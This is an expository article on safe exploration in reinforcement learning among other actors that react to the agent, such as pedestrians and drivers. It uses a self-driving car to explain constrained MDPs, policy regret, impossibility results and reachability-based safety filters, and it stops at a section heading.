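# Safe exploration around other actors whose behavior the agent cannot predict

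## How other actors change the problem of safe exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, to collect more reward. Safe exploration means letting the agent try actions to learn while keeping the chance of serious harm below a stated limit, both during and after learning. Much of the research has dealt with fixed hazards, such as water, walls or the ground beneath a helicopter. The problem changes when the hazards are people, drivers or other learning machines, because they respond to what the agent tries and may remember it.

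A car is learning to turn left across oncoming traffic at a corner where a pedestrian may step off the curb. The car is the ego agent, whose actions its designers control and whose safety they have to judge. The pedestrian and the oncoming drivers are other actors. The car earns reward for getting through the corner quickly, and its failure set, the states that count as harm, contains every collision. It has to try the turn to learn how small a gap in traffic it can use, or how people respond when it creeps forward. Driverless taxis already work at corners like this one. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's robotaxis and pedestrians and cyclists. It also cites company data that put the cars well below human drivers in serious-injury crashes.

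### Exploring alone

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best can keep repeating a mediocre one, because it never learns whether the alternatives are better. The primer *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest remedy, epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. If the car makes ten decisions a second, a turn lasts six seconds, and ε is 1 percent, the chance that a turn contains no random action is 0.99 to the power 60, or about 55 percent. The car would therefore take at least one random action in the middle of an intersection in nearly half of all turns.

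More sophisticated exploration isn't necessarily safer. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that pursuing a coherent but bad plan over a long stretch could do more damage than scattered random moves. Much of the theory also leaves out danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe that the field mostly studies environments in which every state is reachable from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a car, which cannot undo hitting someone. Cohen and colleagues prove that without the assumption, sufficiently thorough exploration is ruinous under fairly general conditions.

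The usual way to put safety into the mathematics is a constraint. A Markov decision process consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $r(s, a)$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard extension, which adds a cost $c(s, a)$ and a limit $d$. The agent looks for the policy that does the following:

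$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If the cost is 1 when the car enters the failure set and 0 otherwise, and a collision ends the episode, the constrained quantity is roughly the probability of a collision. Discounting makes this approximate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision sixty steps into the turn counts as 0.55 of a collision. A designer who wants $d$ to be a literal probability should leave the costs undiscounted.

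It also matters when the limit applies. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most theoretical results concern the final policy after training, and that keeping every intermediate policy within the limit is much harder. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder problem, requiring the expected cost to stay below $d$ in every episode of learning. The agent starts with a cautious policy known to be safe. While it tries something new, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost, and it switches back to the cautious policy before the sum exceeds the budget. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a different method, in which the agent keeps a set of states it has certified as safe. It finds states in that set that are one action away from a possibly safe but uncertified state, and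 expands the set by directing its exploration to the one where its uncertainty is greatest.

Methods like these can give real guarantees, but Wendl and colleagues assume that the next state equals $f(s_t, a_t)$ plus random noise, where $f$ is unknown but fixed and the noise at each step is independent of everything else. This describes a robot on gravel reasonably well. The pedestrian would have to be part of either $f$ or the noise, and it isn't obvious that she fits in either.

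### Adding the pedestrian

A Markov game treats the pedestrian as an agent too. In this model, several agents act at once and the next state depends on all their actions. With the car and one pedestrian, the transition function becomes $P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{car}}, a_{\text{ped}})$, and the two may have different rewards and costs. Some costs are hard to divide between them. Whether they collide depends on both their positions, and Kushwaha and colleagues list such joint constraints as a hard case for methods that try to give each agent its own share of the safety problem.

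Sometimes the game collapses back into the simpler model. Suppose the pedestrian follows a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{ped}}$ that depends only on the current state. Then the car can average over her choices:

$$P_{\text{car}}(s' \mid s, a_{\text{car}}) = \sum_{a_{\text{ped}}} \pi_{\text{ped}}(a_{\text{ped}} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{car}}, a_{\text{ped}})$$

This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with an unfamiliar transition function, and single-agent methods apply to it if their other assumptions hold. The difficulty therefore comes from how another person responds to what she observes, not from her presence alone.

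### Reaction, memory and stale data

A car that creeps toward a pedestrian to learn what she will do may change the hazard it is trying to measure. She may step back or hurry across before the car commits, whereas a pothole stays the same depth whether the car creeps or waits. The averaging above still works when she reacts to the car, so long as the state includes whatever she reacts to. In practice, she may be reacting to whether the car seemed to hesitate, or to a glance at the empty driver's seat. If the state omits these, her behavior will look random when it is not.

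Other actors also learn. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) write the probability of another agent's action as $P(a_j \mid H)$, where $H$ is the whole history of observations, and treat an agent that responds only to the latest observation as a special case. A commuter who uses the same corner every morning also responds to what she saw on earlier mornings. After two weeks she knows that the car always brakes, and she stops checking. Wendl and colleagues, like most researchers, divide learning into episodes and return the agent to a fresh starting state after each one. The car can be reset this way, but the commuter still remembers how it behaved on earlier days.

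Reducing exploration during training is sensible in a fixed environment, but it can make an agent exploitable when an adversary is predicting its choices. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments on small grids, includes a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. A hidden adversary estimates the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to pick. Rainbow, a well-known learning algorithm of the time, coped at first by accident. It walked into a wall until random exploration pushed it left or right, which made it hard to predict. As the training schedule lowered the exploration rate, the agent became easier to exploit and its results got worse.

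The last difference is that data collected under one policy may not predict how people will respond to another. Suppose a car has made ten thousand timid turns and logged how often people stepped out in front of it, and engineers then release a bolder version. The bolder car will enter small gaps for which the log has few cases, and people who have come to know it may behave differently even in the old situations. A common way to apply old data to new conditions is to assume that the mix of situations may change but the relation between situation and outcome stays the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable. There is a specific reason to doubt it when people adapt to the car, because the relation then depends partly on the car's own policy. Researchers call the resulting change policy-induced shift.

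### Four kinds of actor

How much this matters depends on what the other actor wants. An indifferent pedestrian, looking at a phone, walks at the same pace whatever the car does. A cooperative one waits, or waves the car through. A self-interested one wants to get across and will take advantage of the car's caution to save ten seconds. A hostile one steps out in order to make the car stop. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to the gridworlds with language models as the agents, includes only cooperative, neutral and adversarial actors. It leaves out self-interested ones, which are probably the most common kind on a road.

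Different kinds of actor call for different and sometimes opposite behavior. The room with the foe has two variants, one in which a friend tries to put the reward where the agent will look, and one in which the reward is placed by chance. With the friend, the agent should keep choosing the same box so that the friend can guess correctly. With the foe, it has to randomize, and with chance, it should learn which box holds the reward more often. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) reports that a basic learning algorithm that ignores the adversary also fails in a game of this sort. Likewise, a predictable car at the corner helps a cooperative pedestrian, who needs to know what it will do next, but it also helps a hostile one plan against it.

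One response is to plan for the worst case every time, assuming that the other actor may take any action in a stated set, including the most harmful. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if others act recklessly, an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up a great deal of reward. For example, if the stated set allows a pedestrian to sprint into the road at any moment, a car that plans this way may never turn.

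### Not knowing which, and not knowing what

Alternatively, the car can infer the other actor's type. A type is a hidden trait of another actor, such as a goal or a level of attention, and a belief is the ego agent's probabilities over types. Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities for two types of pedestrian, attentive and hurried. Attentive pedestrians pause at the curb in 60 percent of observations and hurried ones in 20 percent. If the observations are independent, three pauses in a row multiply the odds that the pedestrian is attentive by 3 × 3 × 3, which raises the probability from 50 to 96 percent.

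In fact she is reading a message and will walk on without looking up, which neither type described. The arithmetic correctly showed which of the two models fit better, but not whether either was any good. Albrecht and Stone explain that such probabilities measure how likely models are relative to each other, so all the probability can settle on one model that is still almost arbitrarily wrong. An agent may use inadequate models without ever finding out.

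Not knowing an actor's type is therefore a milder problem than having no adequate model of it. More observation helps the car identify the type, but if none of its models is adequate, more observation can make it more confident in a mistake. Formal guarantees often assume that an adequate model is available. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that weighs a countable collection of models of its environment and learns with the help of trusted mentors, and it assumes that the true environment is in the collection. An abstract learner's collection can be enormous, but the same assumption is hard to believe for a car with a handful of pedestrian types. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep running into situations for which they have no script.

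Statistical tests offer some protection against a wrong model of another actor. An agent can compare the model's predictions with what the actor does, reject the model when the two differ too much, and switch to a defensive default. Albrecht and Stone add that the agent can't learn from a rejection why the model was wrong or how to repair it. A test also doesn't help much with a pedestrian who behaves like the attentive type until she steps into the road.

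### Where the question came from

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems, and arguably the most studied. Much of the field is still organized around the remedies they described: penalize rare disasters in the objective, learn from demonstrations, explore in simulation, stay in a region where the agent can recover from any error, let a trusted policy override actions it could not undo, or ask a human. The hazards they discussed were mostly inanimate, such as the ground a helicopter might hit or the electrical outlet where a cleaning robot might put a wet mop. The only hazard that could respond to the agent was a tiger, and they advised learning about tigers from a book instead of buying one. That is good advice when the agent can avoid the other actor, but a self-driving car can't avoid encountering pedestrians.

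A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* put safe exploration and robustness to adversaries in separate environments, and neither combined an opponent that reacts to the agent with irreversible harm. In the exploration task, a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island and receives a reading of its distance from the water. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested solved it, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither could use the reading as a constraint. The water did not respond to the robot's behavior. In the adversary task, the opponent could reduce the agent's reward but could not damage the agent.

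Albrecht and Stone's survey, completed in 2017, comes closest to joining research on safe exploration with research on modeling other agents. It lists the safe exploration of other agents' behavior as an open problem, because an action taken to learn how others respond may also change them in unintended ways. Researchers had recognized this problem almost twenty years earlier, but it had since received "relatively little attention". Existing methods looked ahead through possible sequences of actions to estimate what each would reveal, and the computation grew exponentially. Neighboring fields such as experimental design were of limited use because they usually assume that the cost of an experiment is known beforehand, whereas nobody knows beforehand how much harm could follow from teaching the people in a neighborhood that a car always yields. The April 2026 revision of the survey by Kushwaha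 and colleagues still finds that safe reinforcement learning has mostly studied single agents and cooperative teams, and it lists self-interested, adversarial and changing agents as open problems.

### The order of the work

A team building the car must first decide what to guarantee, since some guarantees are impossible if other actors may do anything at all. Any guarantee it can keep will depend on a control bound, the set of actions the safety analysis allows the others to take. Within that bound, the team needs to predict what the others will do and measure how far to trust those predictions. It can then restrict what the learner may try, typically with a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it when it could lead to the failure set.

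Evidence about the people at the corner may later justify looser limits. The car may have to probe for evidence it wouldn't otherwise get, for instance by edging forward to see who stops, and someone has to decide how much risk a probe may carry. People will respond to each new policy the car learns, so each update needs its own safety case. The oncoming cars may be learning as well, which complicates training. Testing starts before release and continues on the road, because people will keep adapting to the car after its training ends.

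## Deciding which guarantee is possible

Many learning algorithms can guarantee that, given enough time in a fixed environment, an agent will do about as well as if its designers had known the right policy from the start. But no algorithm can guarantee this against every actor that adapts. Even a simple actor, such as a pedestrian who never forgives a mistake, can make it impossible.

### Two kinds of regret

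Researchers state the promise in terms of regret, the difference between the loss an agent suffered and the loss of an alternative it could have chosen. Suppose the car meets the same people at its corner on $T$ mornings, and each morning it picks an action from a short list, such as waiting for a large gap or creeping forward. Its loss on morning $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the others may react to anything the car has done so far, the loss is a function of the whole sequence of actions, $f_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$. The car observes only the loss of the action it took, which theorists call bandit feedback. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares the car's actions $X_1, \ldots, X_T$ with a single fixed action $y$:

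$$\text{ordinary regret} = \max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, X_t) - f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, y)\big)\Big]$$

The alternative $y$ replaces only the current action, and the past stays as the car made it. Say the car has been timid for thirty-nine mornings and the commuters have stopped checking before they cross. On the fortieth, ordinary regret compares it with a bold car that suddenly turns up among people used to a timid one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this situation could never arise, since the others would be reacting to one sequence of actions while the player secretly played another. They define policy regret, which gives the alternative a history of its own:

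$$\text{policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_t)\Big] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \ldots, y)$$

The comparison is now with a car that drove boldly from the first day and encountered the habits people would have formed in response. If nobody reacts to the car's past actions, the two quantities are equal.

Aiming for the wrong guarantee can do damage. An algorithm could keep its ordinary regret low by repeating an action that provokes the others into making the next round bad for it whatever it does, because every alternative would then look equally bad. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. In the paper's version, players who minimize ordinary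 regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 each, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to time.

The two measures do not always conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that both can be low when each side uses a learning rule that has low ordinary regret and makes only slightly different choices if the other side's last few moves change. This result is useful for two trading programs, but a designer can't count on a pedestrian to follow such a rule.

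### An actor that never forgets the first move

A short proof shows that no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose the learner's first action is $y$ with probability $p > 0$. The actor assigns a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of the learner's later actions.

The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$. It would have lost nothing if it had played any other action from the start, so its policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly with $T$. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every round.

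Randomizing reduces the policy regret an actor can force but does not eliminate it. With $k$ actions, at least one has probability $1/k$ or more of being the learner's first choice, and an actor that knows the algorithm can punish that one. With two actions and 1,000 mornings, the actor can force an expected policy regret of at least 499.5.

An actor can also do this without holding a grudge. EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, assigns each action a probability and shifts probability away from actions that have led to higher losses. Arora and colleagues describe an actor that runs the same computation and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it next. The probabilities then converge to uniform and EXP3's loss grows in proportion to time, whereas an agent that stuck to any one action would lose much less.

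The proofs that EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ even against "adaptive" adversaries don't contradict the points above. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) explains that those proofs concern ordinary regret. Anyone who relies on a regret bound for an agent that works among people should check which definition of regret it uses.

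### Two partners who want different first moves

The actor in that proof is malicious, or at least very odd. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, show that partners who are willing to cooperate can cause the same trouble. In their example, the learner receives these payoffs per round:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
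|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the car meets the same delivery driver every morning at a one-lane bridge. Both get across quickly if their plans match, but they waste the morning if the plans clash. The driver can also park and wait until the bridge is empty, which is slow but works whatever the car does.

One possible driver plays 1 until the car plays 2, then plays 3 forever. The other plays 2 until the car plays 1, then plays 3 forever. Game theorists call these strategies grim triggers. The car earns 2 per round if it starts with the move that matches the driver's and keeps playing it, but a wrong first move leaves it with 1 per round forever.

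Let $q$ be the probability that the car's first move is 1. Its long-run average is at most $2q + 1(1-q) = 1 + q$ against the first driver and at most $2 - q$ against the second. These bounds add up to 3, so the two averages cannot both exceed 1.5. The car gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin once and keeping to the result. Knowing the payoffs and that the driver is one of these two types doesn't improve the guarantee, because the car would learn which type it faces only after the first round, when its first move has already limited its average.

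Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may look unrealistic among people who want to cooperate. They add that a partner could reasonably fall back on a safe routine when the other side's first moves are unexpected.

One option is to change what the learner is compared with. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) considers an environment that permanently punishes any change of action, and proposes comparing the learner with an expert placed in the learner's current situation. After the learner changes its action, it does badly, but so would every expert. This comparison is reasonable for judging learning, but it is a very bad way to judge safety. Once a car has hit someone, no policy placed in its position could undo the harm, so the comparison doesn't count the collision against the car's policy.

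### Partners who forgive

The other response is to assume that the effects of the learner's past actions on its partner fade. Loftin and Oliehoek examine two versions of this assumption. They call a partner flexible if a trial of fixed length gives a reliable estimate of an action's long-run value, whatever happened before the trial. Formally, each action $e$ has a long-run value $\mu_e$, and if the learner plays $e$ for $s$ rounds after any history, the expected distance between its average payoff and $\mu_e$ is at most $c\,s^{-r}$, where the constants $c$ and $r > 1/4$ are the same for every history. Against a flexible partner, a learner can try each action for long enough and keep the best, and earlier algorithms do this with no regret in the long run.

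Even an ordinary learning rule like fictitious play violates flexibility. In fictitious play, a player counts how often the other side has taken each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the delivery driver learns this way, and the car has played 1 for a thousand mornings before it tries 2. The driver's counts still favor 1, so the car earns nothing on each of the next thousand mornings. Then the driver switches, and the car earns 2 every morning. A trial of 500 mornings would have estimated the action's value at 0, when its true value is 2. If the car had first played 1 for ten thousand mornings, a trial of 5,000 would have been just as misleading, so no fixed trial length is enough.

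Still, this driver eventually adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if committing to an action $e$ from any point onward yields the same long-run average $\mu_e$, whatever happened before. Fictitious play is open-ended in fully cooperative games, but grim triggers are not. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm, however long it explores, always finds the best action against open-ended partners, even though the learner can repair every mistake.

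The proof uses a game with $N$ actions in which both players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner eventually settles on one action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, whenever the learner plays the action it was least likely to settle on, the partner plays that action in the next round. Otherwise the partner keeps playing at random. A learner that has settled on any other action earns an average of $1/N$ per round and never discovers that repeating the least likely action would earn it 1 in every round after the first.

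A learner that never stops switching fails in another way. The partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current action, plays at random until that time has almost certainly passed, and would start matching only then. Any action would give a reward of 1 if the learner stayed with it long enough, but the learner keeps switching too early. Mixing the two approaches helps only partly. With $N$ actions, the learner still falls short of the best action in the worst case by about $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$ per round, which is 0.32 for ten actions.

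This partner has to know the learner's algorithm completely. Against a learner that may or may not settle, it may even have to perform a calculation that no computer can finish. Whether the result holds for computable partners is an open problem. The theorem therefore poorly predicts what a delivery driver will do, but it does show that forgiveness alone is too weak an assumption to support a guarantee.

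Assuming that partners are sensible does not guarantee cooperation either. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies a population whose members each keep their ordinary regret low and do well when paired with one another. A newcomer can still fail, because the members may rely on arbitrary conventions, such as a sequence of opening moves that works like a handshake. If the newcomer first watches members deal with each other, it can imitate them long enough to reach a cooperative pattern and then commit to it. This takes far fewer observations than copying their whole behavior. A car, for example, would study how local drivers negotiate the bridge with each other before trying to cross it.

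### Actors with short memories

Learning becomes possible again if memory is limited, so that the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current action and its previous $m$ actions. In this case, Arora and colleagues show how to convert any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. They divide the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$. The algorithm picks one action per batch, the agent plays it throughout, and the algorithm then receives the average loss as if the batch had been a single round.

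During the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the actor still remembers the previous batch, so the losses partly reflect an action the agent has abandoned. After that, the actor remembers only the current action and behaves exactly as it would have if the agent had played that action from the beginning. The losses from these later rounds are the ones needed to measure policy regret.

If the original algorithm has ordinary regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

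$$\tau\, R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term arises because the agent has only $T/\tau$ decisions to learn from, each repeated $\tau$ times. The second covers the $m$ contaminated rounds in each batch, and the last covers an incomplete batch at the end. For a finite set of actions, $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, so the first term is of order $\sqrt{T\tau}$. Longer batches increase the first term and shrink the second. The two balance when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which makes the total of order $T^{2/3}$.

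The regret per round therefore goes to zero, but slowly. With two actions and an actor that remembers five rounds, the leading term of the bound for EXP3 is about $12.8\,T^{2/3}$. After a million rounds, that term is still 0.13 per round, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about two billion rounds.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no algorithm can beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. The proof adds 1 to the learner's loss for every change of action, an idea Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had used in a slightly different setting. The losses of two actions wander up and down together, with one always lower by about $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that keeps choosing the same action can't see this gap, and it needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to discover which action is better. If it switches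 less, it may lose an extra $T^{-1/3}$ in each of $T$ rounds, which also adds up to $T^{2/3}$.

The memory assumption limits how long the learner's actions affect play, which is easy to confuse with how much an actor can remember. The unforgiving driver at the bridge needs to remember only yesterday. He parks today if he parked yesterday or if the car made the wrong move yesterday, so a single wrong move makes him park every day from then on. Liu and colleagues criticize the assumption for this reason, pointing out that an early deviation can change play long after $m$ rounds even when every player has a finite memory.

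Holding an action steady through a long batch also gives the other actor more to study if it is learning to beat that action. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes this problem in games, where each use of a strategy shows the opponent what the strategy does, so past wins can overstate its chance of winning the next game. Between sessions of a 120,000-hand match, the poker program Libratus computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

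### From single actions to whole policies

A drive involves many decisions, and a policy has to specify an action for every state at every step. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that limiting the actor's memory is not enough to make learning efficient. Even if the actor's way of reacting never changes and it responds only to the learner's current policy, it may respond in unrelated ways to two almost identical policies. The learner then has to try every policy. With two actions, ten states and six steps, there are $2^{60}$ deterministic policies, more than a billion billion.

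They make learning possible again by assuming that the actor is consistent, meaning that if two policies agree on what to do in a given state at a given step, the actor responds to both in the same way there. If the actor also has limited memory and its way of reacting doesn't change over time, policy regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$. They argue that consistency is natural for self-interested actors, who gain nothing by responding arbitrarily. It is less natural for a pedestrian who sees the car brake for a dog in a parking lot and concludes that she can step out in front of it at the corner, because her response at the corner then depends on what the car did in the parking lot. If consistency holds only approximately, their bound for actors with longer memories gains a term that grows linearly with time.

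*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ result to learners that see only part of the state. It assumes that the actor's responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy and that the true model is among those the learner considers. The algorithm keeps one policy at a time, discards the first episodes while the actor adjusts, and drops the policy once the data contradict the model behind it. The algorithm also handles actors whose memories fade gradually. If an actor's impression of the car keeps 90 percent of its weight from one episode to the next, and the car plans for 10,000 episodes, the car must discard the first 99 episodes under each new policy.

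People cross in front of the car during the discarded episodes too. The algorithm also picks whichever policy would do best under the most favorable model that still fits the data. This optimism helps it learn quickly, but near pedestrians it means trying a small gap because the pedestrians might turn out to be careful.

### Low payoff and physical harm

All these results concern long-run payoff. At the bridge, for example, the wrong first move halves the car's payoff forever but injures nobody. A much stronger guarantee is sometimes possible for avoiding the failure set. The impossibility proof needs an actor that can impose a loss of 1 whatever the learner does, and if that loss stands for a collision, the actor can cause one at will. Suppose instead that the car always has an action that, whatever the others do within stated limits, keeps it out of the failure set and leaves it with another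 such action. If the car chooses only these actions, it never collides while the limits hold, and it doesn't need to know anything about the others' memories, goals or ways of learning.

The condition is hard to meet. A car that travels at 5 meters per second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 2.5 meters to stop. If a pedestrian may step out one meter ahead, the car cannot rely on braking then and must have chosen a lower speed beforehand. Reachability analysis checks whether the condition holds in every situation, and the result depends on what the other actors may do.

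This kind of safety also doesn't guarantee progress, since a car that plans for the worst case may never turn. How much progress the car loses by being cautious depends on how people react to it, and the impossibility results apply in full to that loss.

### The guarantees on offer

A designer can guarantee that the car will stay out of the failure set for every sequence of actions that other people might choose from a stated set. This worst-case guarantee holds even if people learn how the car behaves or hold grudges, because it already covers every sequence they could choose from that set. It no longer holds if someone takes an action outside the stated set.

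A weaker promise is that harm will occur with at most a stated probability. That probability needs a unit, such as per turn or per year. If a car makes a thousand independent turns a day, a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 per turn amounts to 1 percent per day and 97 percent per year. If the car keeps changing its policy, the designer can divide a total risk among the versions. Arora uses a similar scheme for statistical error, allotting $\delta/(2e^2)$ to the policy numbered $e$, so that the sum never exceeds $\delta$ however many policies follow. With a total of 1 percent, the tenth policy gets 0.005 percent.

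Probabilistic guarantees also differ in what the probability refers to. The bounds of Nguyen-Tang and Arora hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over chance events in the game, for any opponent that meets their assumptions. They limit regret rather than collisions. A probability estimated from logs applies only to the policy the car was using when the logs were recorded.

The weakest guarantee concerns an average over time. Policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over a million turns allows a total loss on the order of 10,000 units, which is acceptable if a unit is a minute of waiting but not if it is a collision. Wendl and colleagues impose a stricter rule that limits the expected cost in every episode, so safe episodes cannot offset a dangerous one.

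A team can choose a different guarantee for each kind of loss. For the car at the corner, it could promise no collision with anyone who stays within stated limits on speed and acceleration, and give a probability that someone exceeds those limits. For the time the car loses by waiting, a bound on policy regret would be enough, provided the team also states how long it assumes people remember the car's past actions.

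## Setting limits on what others might do

To guarantee that it will never hit anyone who stays within stated limits, a car needs those limits and a way to check that it can always escape any behavior they allow, but it does not have to forecast what people will do.

### Safety as a game against the other actor

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the most thorough way to do the check. It treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the ego agent tries to stay as far as possible from the failure set and the other actor tries to force it in. The analysis applies even when the other actor means no harm, because a car that can cope with the most harmful thing a pedestrian could do within the limits can also cope with anything else she could do within them.

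Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the version for discrete time steps, known as the Isaacs equation:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\ \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\ V\big(f(x, u, d)\big) \Big\}$$

The state $x$ holds the positions and speeds of both parties. The margin $g(x)$ measures how far they currently are from the failure set and is negative inside it. For instance, it could be the distance between the car and the pedestrian minus a required clearance. The car picks an action $u$ from its options $\mathcal{U}$, the pedestrian picks $d$ from the control bound $\mathcal{D}$, and $f$ gives the next state.

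The inner minimum selects the pedestrian's most harmful action, and the maximum selects the car's action that leaves it best off against that response. The outer minimum compares the result with the present margin. Without it, a car that will be well clear in five seconds would count as safe even if it hit the pedestrian first. $V(x)$ is therefore the smallest margin the car can guarantee from now on. Where $V$ is zero or more, the car can stay out of the failure set forever, provided the pedestrian keeps to $\mathcal{D}$. Where $V$ is negative, some behavior allowed by $\mathcal{D}$ leads to a collision whatever the car does.

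Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road and the margin is 4 meters. The car can steer left, steer right or brake, and she can jump to either side. The next state has a value of −1 if both go to the same side, 2 if they go to opposite sides, and 1 if the car brakes, whichever way she jumps. The worst result is −1 for steering and 1 for braking, so the car brakes, and $V = \min\{4, 1\} = 1$.

The order of the maximum and the minimum matters. As written, the pedestrian chooses after seeing what the car does. If the car could see her jump first, it could steer to the other side and guarantee 2. In reality both move at once. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, point out that the two orders can give different values in realistic problems, so a robot that needs a guarantee has to plan for the order that is worse for it.

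$V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts with $V = g$ for every state and repeatedly recalculates $V$ for every state from the right-hand side. Each round looks one step further ahead. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that the values often settle because, once a vehicle has had enough time to steer out of danger, more time rarely changes the result. For a small vehicle on a race track with no other actors, looking five seconds ahead was enough.

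### Two cars swapping lanes

A cruder method computes every place the other actor could reach within some period and keeps the ego agent out of all of them. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that this forward calculation is too cautious because it leaves out the ego car's ability to watch and respond. If the other driver swerves two seconds from now, the ego car can swerve too. The Isaacs equation works backward from collisions and includes these later responses, because the value of the next state is computed on the assumption that the car will act as well as it can from there on.

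Leung and colleagues tried the backward calculation on a full-size test car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes in a short distance at about 8 meters per second. In most trials the second car was simulated, and a person drove it with a joystick, sometimes swerving carelessly into the test car's path. The researchers computed $V$ beforehand and stored it in a table. The test car looked up $V$ 100 times a second and restricted its steering and braking only when $V$ came close to zero. It avoided collisions even when the other driver behaved dangerously, and it strayed less from its planned path than a version that switched to the most evasive maneuver available.

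However, $V$ dropped below zero for a time in these trials, which the theory rules out for a car that starts in the safe set. The researchers attribute this to differences between the model and the real car. An earlier report on the project, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), identifies two errors in the model. It let the human-driven car change the curvature of its path instantaneously, which no real car can do, and this made the test car too cautious. It also left out the lag in the test car's steering, and so overestimated that car's ability to escape.

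When the two cars drove side by side at similar speeds, this caution made the unsafe region around them so wide that the human-driven car could make the test car swerve while staying in its own lane. In some faster runs, the test car swerved entirely out of its lane. According to the 2018 report, the simplest remedy is to add a steering variable for each car. That would increase the model's variables from seven to nine, and computing with seven was already difficult.

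### Why the exact calculation stops at six or seven variables

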